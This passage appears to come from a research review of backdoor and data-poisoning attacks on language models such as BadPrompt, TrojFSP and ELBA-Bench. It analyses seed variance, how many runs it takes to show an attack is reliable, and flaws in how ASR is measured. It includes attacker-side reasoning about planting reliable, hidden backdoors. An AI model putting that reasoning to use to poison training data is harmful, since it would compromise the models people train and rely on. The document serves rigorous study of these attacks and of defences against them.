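Lelle's test of LoRA's rank, which sets how many parameters LoRA adds, is a clearer exception. With 25 poisoned examples, the mean ASR was 100% at ranks 16 and 32 but only 52.8% at rank 8, where Lelle describes the spread between seeds as tight. The attack apparently succeeded about half the time in each of the three rank-8 models, so a middling average doesn't always mean that some runs succeeded and others failed.

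The unstable zone also shifts when other parts of the attack change. With 25 poisoned examples and a longer trigger made of common words, the mean ASR fell from 100% to 79.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points. On Llama 3.2 1B, two poisoned models reached about 90% and 97%, while a third reached only 30%. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters had an ASR of 58% with five poisoned examples, which had no effect on the smaller Qwen model. An attacker therefore can't tell from the number of poisoned examples alone whether an attack is safely above its threshold.

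BadPrompt's appendix allows a second test. Cai and colleagues give a mean and standard deviation for the full attack and for three weakened versions of it, on five datasets and two prompt-tuning methods. Leaving out one apparent copying error, that makes 39 results:

| Mean ASR | Number of results | Median standard deviation | Range of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 11 | 2.0 | 0.2–5.9 |
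| 85% to 95% | 13 | 5.6 | 0.4–12.8 |
| Below 85% | 15 | 10.2 | 1.6–17.2 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that fitting a trigger to each example makes the attack more stable. The table suggests a simpler explanation, that anything pushing ASR towards 100% reduces the spread, though both could be true. The lowest band again includes exceptions, such as a mean of 80.4% with a standard deviation of 1.6.

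Attacks on image classifiers are stable across seeds when many training images are poisoned. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) retrained four attacks with five seeds each, poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images. ASR varied by less than half a point for three of the attacks, probably because about 2,500 poisoned images was far more than they needed. Yet two measures of the traces a backdoor leaves inside the model varied by about 17% from seed to seed, so models with the same ASR can still differ internally.

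The pattern is partly arithmetic. ASR can't exceed 100%, so runs that average 99% can't differ by much. A small spread across a few runs also doesn't prove that an attack is reliable. If an attack fails completely in one run out of 20 and succeeds in the rest, its standard deviation is about 22 points. But a paper that tests five runs has a 77% chance of seeing no failures, and it will then report a standard deviation of almost zero.

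Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments avoid the unstable zone, which presumably lies between the 100 poisoned documents that failed and the 250 that worked.

### How many runs it takes to show reliability

If an attack fails with probability q, the chance that r runs all succeed is (1 − q)^r. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with r successes, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

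$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/r}$$

| Runs, all successful | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

BadPrompt and TrojFSP can show at most five successes in five runs for a single setting, and an attack with that record could still fail almost half the time. Showing that an attack works at least 90% of the time takes 29 runs without a failure, or 46 runs with one failure.

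Pooling results helps only if the runs are similar enough. TrojFSP had no failures in 75 runs, which would put its failure rate below 4% if they were all repeats of one experiment. But the runs cover 15 different pairings of model and dataset, so although TrojFSP is unlikely to fail often in general, it could still do so on one difficult pairing. Similarly, if all 24 of Souly and colleagues' runs with 250 documents succeeded, the failure rate would be below 12%, but only as an average over eight combinations of model and dataset.

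Pooling results across papers is less useful than it looks, because different papers can share the same seeds. Cai and colleagues, for example, followed earlier few-shot papers in using the seeds 13, 21, 42, 87 and 100. If ten papers all report success with those seeds, they may have tested ten attacks on the same five training sets.

Comparing attacks that use different numbers of poisoned examples takes even more runs. Suppose the backdoor installs in 60% of runs with two poisoned examples and in 90% with four. A study would need about 32 runs of each attack for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

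Doing this many runs is practical. Pallakonda and colleagues estimate that all 161 of their runs took at most 270 hours of processor time on A100s, a common type of data-centre chip. At that rate, 29 runs would take about 49 hours.

### Mean, median, worst run and installation rate

Across the four SilentCall runs, the mean ASR is 77.8%, the median is 94.1% and the lowest is 23.1%. Two of the four runs installed the backdoor.

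The mean attack success rate is useful to an attacker who plants poisoned data and waits for many victims to train on it. If each victim trains once and receives the same number of triggered inputs, the mean is the share of those inputs that will work. The attacker also needs the installation rate to tell whether a few victims are completely exposed or all of them are partly exposed, since both cases can produce the same mean.

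If the attacker is a service that can discard failed runs, its worst run hardly matters because it will never release that model. Its chance of at least one success in r runs is 1 − (1 − p)^r, where p is the chance that any one run succeeds. If p is one half, five runs give a 97% chance. But SilentCall's two successes in four runs leave p very uncertain. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the attacker would need two runs if p were 93% and 42 if p were 7%.

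Variation between seeds matters a great deal to an attacker who gets only one attempt. For a defender, the worst case is the run with the highest attack success rate (ASR), because a real attacker may have kept that one. An average ASR of 50% over several seeds should therefore not reassure a user, since one of the runs may have reached 100%.

A median does not show failures when fewer than half of the runs fail. Five runs at 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% and 0% have a median of 100%, the same as five perfect runs. Souly and colleagues plotted medians of five runs for Llama, which show how a typical run performs but not how often the attack fails. A median is more useful alongside the lowest and highest scores.

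Variation between seeds can also distort tests of a defence. Suppose a researcher trains one backdoored model without the defence and another with it, and ASR is 99.7% for the first and 23.1% for the second. The defence might have worked, but two of SilentCall's runs differ by exactly that much with no defence. If the defence acts on a finished model, the researcher can avoid this problem by measuring ASR on the same model before and after applying it. If the defence changes the training itself, the researcher has to compare installation rates over many seeds.

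## Whether published comparisons between attacks hold up

Variation between seeds is only one reason two papers can report different scores for the same attack. On SST-2, Cai and colleagues report a clean accuracy (CA) of 92.0% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.1% for BadPrompt. Zheng and colleagues ran BadPrompt on the same dataset to compare it with their own attack, TrojFSP, and got a CA of 68.0% and an ASR of 86.1%. Both teams used RoBERTa-large and 16 training examples per class.

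### Two scores for BadPrompt

The main difference is that Cai and colleagues trained the whole model when they tested BadPrompt, while Zheng and colleagues froze the model and trained only the prompt. Zheng and colleagues also seem to have replaced DART, the prompt-tuning method used to get the 92.0%, with 20 trainable tokens in front of a short fixed template.

The attack probably doesn't cause more than half of the 24-point gap in clean accuracy (CA). A clean prompt scored only 78.1% with the model frozen, so about 14 points of the gap would remain even without a backdoor.

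| Attack | Whole model trainable | Model frozen |
|---|---|---|
| BadPrompt | CA 92.0%, ASR 97.1% | CA 68.0%, ASR 86.1% |
| TrojFSP | Not reported | CA 77.5%, ASR 99.3% |

The two attacks can be compared directly only with the model frozen, where TrojFSP leads by 9.5 points on clean accuracy and 13.2 on attack success rate. That comparison suits a user who wants a prompt to add to an unmodified model. But a user who wants a fully trained model could get 92% accuracy from BadPrompt and would have little reason to accept TrojFSP's 77.5%. Zheng and colleagues designed TrojFSP's remedies for a small prompt, and it is unknown how well those remedies would work if the whole model were trainable.

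Freezing the model also handicaps BToP and NOTABLE, two other attacks in the same comparison, because both work by corrupting the pretrained model.

Tuning may also account for some of TrojFSP's lead. Zheng and colleagues explored its settings, such as the share of poisoned examples and the number of poisoned tokens, on SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, then compared it with its rivals on the same dataset and model. They don't explain how they tuned the rivals or how many poisoned examples each one had. This could matter a lot for BadPrompt, since Cai and colleagues picked the best number of poisoned examples for each dataset.

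The paper also claims more than its comparison supports. It says TrojFSP improves CA by 4% to 9% and ASR by 9% to 48% "across various PLMs" (pretrained language models) and many tasks. The comparison covers one model and three datasets, and the CA improvement falls within the stated range only on SST-2. TrojFSP's lead in CA over PromptAttack was 0.9 points on MR and 1.9 on SST-5.

### What five runs can show

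Zheng and colleagues give a figure in brackets, most likely a standard deviation, beside TrojFSP's main scores but not beside its rivals' scores. Even TrojFSP's own effect on accuracy is hard to measure from five runs. On SST-2, CA fell from 78.1 (2.2) with a clean prompt to 77.5 (2.6) with the backdoored one. If the ten runs were independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2.2^2+2.6^2}{5}}=1.52$$

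Multiplying the standard error by 2.31, the value of t for two groups of five, gives a 95% confidence interval of ±3.5 points. The backdoor may therefore have lowered accuracy by as much as 4.1 points or raised it by as much as 2.9.

Pairing the runs could narrow this interval. The experimenter would train a clean prompt and a backdoored prompt on the same split with the same seed, subtract one score from the other, and average the five differences. As with FLEX's shared episodes, the effect of a difficult training set would mostly cancel. If ρ is the correlation between the paired scores, the standard error becomes

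$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{2.2^2+2.6^2-2\rho(2.2)(2.6)}{5}}$$

| Correlation ρ | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | ±4.2 |
| 0.5 | ±3.0 |
| 0.8 | ±1.9 |
| 0.9 | ±1.4 |

With five paired differences, the critical value of t rises to 2.78, so pairing widens the interval unless the correlation is above about 0.3. Even with a correlation of 0.9, five pairs aren't enough to establish a drop of 0.6 points. Establishing it would take about 29 pairs with a correlation of 0.8, or about 125 runs of each kind without pairing.

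There is better evidence that the backdoor reduces accuracy. CA was lower with the backdoored prompt in all 15 pairings of model and dataset, by an average of 1.4 points. If the backdoor made no difference and the pairings were independent, the chance of CA being lower in all 15 would be one in 32,768. Pairings that share a dataset may not be independent, but the pattern is still hard to explain by luck.

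TrojFSP's lead over BadPrompt on SST-2 is better supported than its lead over PromptAttack on MR. If BadPrompt's scores varied as much as TrojFSP's did, the interval on SST-2 would be about 3.8 points either way, much smaller than TrojFSP's 9.5-point lead. On MR, the same assumption about PromptAttack gives an interval of about 2.6 points either way, so TrojFSP's 0.9-point lead could easily be chance.

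TrojFSP's scores on MR also differ within the paper. CA is 75.5% and ASR is 97.3% in the main results, but they are 73.1% and 98.2% in the comparison with other attacks. Both tables are for RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per class, so the stated settings don't explain the difference. A simple copying error is less likely because the SST-2 and SST-5 scores match exactly between the tables, and the second pair of MR scores doesn't match the results for either of the other two models.

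Zheng and colleagues may have run the MR experiment twice. A 2.4-point gap in clean accuracy between two averages of five runs is just within what chance could produce. The gap is also more than twice TrojFSP's lead over PromptAttack on MR, so the size of that lead depends heavily on which score is right.

### How the metric changes the ranking

Suppose two attacks both aim for the label "negative", and the test set has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. Without the trigger, attack A's model mislabels 40 of the positive reviews as "negative", and attack B's model mislabels five. With the trigger, those reviews stay mislabeled, and the total number of mislabeled positive reviews rises to 85 for A and 81 for B. Both models label every triggered negative review "negative".

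| Inputs counted in ASR | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 triggered reviews | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| The 100 positive reviews | 85% | 81% |
| Positive reviews classified correctly without the trigger | 75% | 80% |

Attack A does better by the first two counts and attack B by the third. The trigger changed 76 answers in B's model but only 45 in A's. Much of the A model's score comes from a general bias towards "negative".

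Zheng and colleagues define attack success rate (ASR) over all triggered inputs, whereas Cai and colleagues count only inputs that the model classified correctly without the trigger. Cai and colleagues also say that they put triggers into every test example. Taken literally, that would limit ASR to around 50% on a balanced two-class task, because a trigger that forces the answer "negative" can't make the model misclassify a negative review. They report scores near 97%, so they must have either left out reviews from the target class or counted them as successes.

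Including the target class also makes attacks look more alike. Let π be the target class's share of the test set. If the model gives the target label to every triggered input that already belongs there, the success rate on the remaining inputs is

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\pi}{1-\pi}$$

On a balanced two-class task, half the test reviews already belong to the target class (π = 0.5). If Zheng and colleagues counted those reviews in the attack success rate, BadPrompt's 86.1% with the model frozen means that the trigger worked on about 72% of the other reviews, and TrojFSP's 99.3% means about 99%. The gap between the attacks would then be about 26 points instead of 13.

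Cai and colleagues rank attacks by the sum of CA and ASR, which can also mislead because a classifier that always gives the target label scores 150 out of 200. Zheng and colleagues' plain attack, without any of their remedies, scores 150.6. Adding the remedy for class imbalance raises CA by almost 12 points but lowers the sum to 149.7, so the attack is slightly worse by this measure. In the frozen comparison, PromptAttack has the highest CA of the rivals but ranks last with a sum of 123.6, well below the constant classifier.

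### Common tests on image models

Benchmark studies try to avoid these problems by running many attacks under the same conditions. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) did this for attacks on image classifiers in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* They first ran four attacks 100 times each, under conditions close to those in the original papers. Two were backdoor attacks with correct labels, which succeeded in 86% and 69% of trials. The other two, feature collision and convex polytope, use no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one chosen image. They succeeded in 92% and 88% of trials.

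Small changes to these conditions had large effects. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, which is standard practice, cut the success rate of feature collision to 51% and that of convex polytope to 19%. Switching to a more widely used network cut one backdoor attack's success rate from 69% to 18%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then kept the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set. Success depended strongly on size but followed no consistent trend, and whether feature collision or convex polytope did better also changed with size. A poisoning rate therefore means little without the size of the dataset. Neither attack uses a trigger, so this doesn't establish that the ranking of two backdoor attacks would also change.

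In the benchmark's standard CIFAR-10 test, 25 of 2,500 training images were poisoned. The two backdoor attacks succeeded in only 5% and 10% of trials, even when the attacker knew which network the victim would train.

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the attacks have no stable ranking. When they trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew succeeded in 26% of trials and Bullseye Polytope in 2%. On another dataset, TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope led by 44% to 32%. That lead comes from only 25 trials and could be chance, but the large advantage Witches' Brew had on CIFAR-10 clearly didn't carry over.

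### ELBA-Bench and large language models

*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 attacks across 12 large language models and 18 datasets, in more than 1,300 experiments. (A different Liu and colleagues attacked few-shot image classifiers.) Seven of the attacks fine-tune the model, and the other five manipulate the text it receives, for example by adding poisoned worked examples to the prompt.

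The benchmark's classification tasks have 400 to 1,400 training examples each, so it is not few-shot in the sense of 16 examples per class. The attacker poisons 10% of the training examples, or 40 to 140 per task. Training makes five passes over the data.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning attacks consistently beat the others on classification, and that no type of trigger is best for both success and stealth on every task. They also find that more capable models were often easier to attack through poisoned step-by-step reasoning.

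One attack without fine-tuning has an overall benchmark score of 82.7, higher than two of the seven fine-tuning attacks (62.5 and 73.3), so the fine-tuning attacks don't consistently score higher. Four of the fine-tuning attacks use LoRA and three use QLoRA, so some differences between them may come from the training method.

The benchmark is broad but gives a single figure for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs. On SST-2, the seven fine-tuning attacks on the smaller Llama 2 model have clean accuracies between 92.25% and 93.75%. With 400 test examples, sampling error is about 2.5 points either way, before counting any variation between training runs, so these scores can't establish which attack preserves accuracy best.

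The sizes of the test sets suggest that, on four of the six classification datasets, ASR counts examples that already belong to the target class. On those four, a model that ignored the trigger would score about 50%, 50%, 25% and 7%. The benchmark's version of BadNets, a simple attack with one fixed trigger word, scored 51.5%, 54.0%, 27.4% and 7.9% on the same Llama 2 model. By the formula above, the 51.5% on SST-2 may mean that the trigger worked on as little as 3% of the non-target reviews, rather than about half.

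A high attack success rate (ASR) can mislead too. On a two-class spam-detection task, five of the seven fine-tuning attacks left the larger Llama 2 model with a clean accuracy (CA) of between 50% and 57.5%. Four of those five had an ASR of 100%, much as a model that always gave the target label would. The paper nevertheless says that fine-tuning attacks do little damage to accuracy. It also reports about 95% CA on all four datasets for one of them, GBTL, on the smaller model, but the table gives 54.75% on spam.

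The overall score doesn't penalise this heavily. It combines the two measures as a weighted harmonic mean, which it averages over models and datasets:

$$\text{Score}=\frac{1}{0.3/\mathrm{CA}+0.7/\mathrm{ASR}}$$

A constant classifier with 50% CA and 100% ASR scores 76.9. A backdoor that keeps CA at 95% and works on 40% of non-target inputs has an ASR of 70% when the target class is included, and scores only 76.0.

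The score also leaves out the false trigger rate, which ELBA-Bench measures separately. On hate speech recognition with Mistral-7B, the CBA attack reached 100% ASR but also responded to 100% of false triggers. GBTL had the same CA, an ASR of 99.5% and a false trigger rate of 4%. CBA still ranks above GBTL overall, by 91.9 to 89.4. An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden would probably prefer GBTL on that task.

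At least one table seems to contain an error. All 12 question-answering scores for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model are identical to those for the 33-billion-parameter model.

### A protocol for fair comparisons

A comparison of few-shot attacks could avoid most of these faults with six rules:

- Every attack uses the same published training splits. Researchers can then compare attacks split by split, which should give narrower intervals than TrojFSP's ±3.5 points.
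- One seed chooses the training data and the poisoned examples, and another controls the training itself, which separates the two sources of variation.
- Each attack gets the same number of tuning attempts and may change the same parts of the model. Otherwise a rival may lose because of its settings, as BadPrompt may have done in the TrojFSP comparison.
- Tuning uses only the labelled examples that the user supplies, and the count includes any held back for validation. FewNLU showed how much scores can change when researchers choose settings in a different way.
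- The paper lists CA and ASR for every run, including the rivals' runs. It measures ASR on non-target inputs and reports how often the model gives those inputs the target label without the trigger, which would expose both a constant classifier and a general bias.
- Researchers plot ASR against the number of poisoned examples, starting at zero to isolate the trigger's own effect, and state the size of the dataset. A curve shows where each attack begins to work, which a single count can't.

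Repeating every experiment across splits and seeds could require too much compute. Ten splits with three training seeds each make 30 runs, and testing six different numbers of poisoned examples raises that to 180 runs per attack. Comparing five attacks would take 900 runs for a single model and dataset.

For models the size of RoBERTa-large, 900 runs would take fairly little computation. With 32 examples and about 25 passes over them per run, the model would process 720,000 examples in total, compared with about 4.7 million in Dodge and colleagues' 625 runs on RTE. Tuning and testing would add to the total, but Cai and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues each used only two consumer graphics cards.

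The objection is stronger for models with billions of parameters. Schwarzschild and colleagues faced the same problem with image models and ran 100 trials for most tests, but only 25 where training from scratch took a lot of computation. Researchers can also save runs by trying each number of poisoned examples once, finding where ASR starts to climb, and using most of their seeds there. They could also test fewer combinations. ELBA-Bench's 1,300 experiments could have covered 130 settings with ten runs each, which would have left out many models and datasets but helped readers tell real differences from chance.
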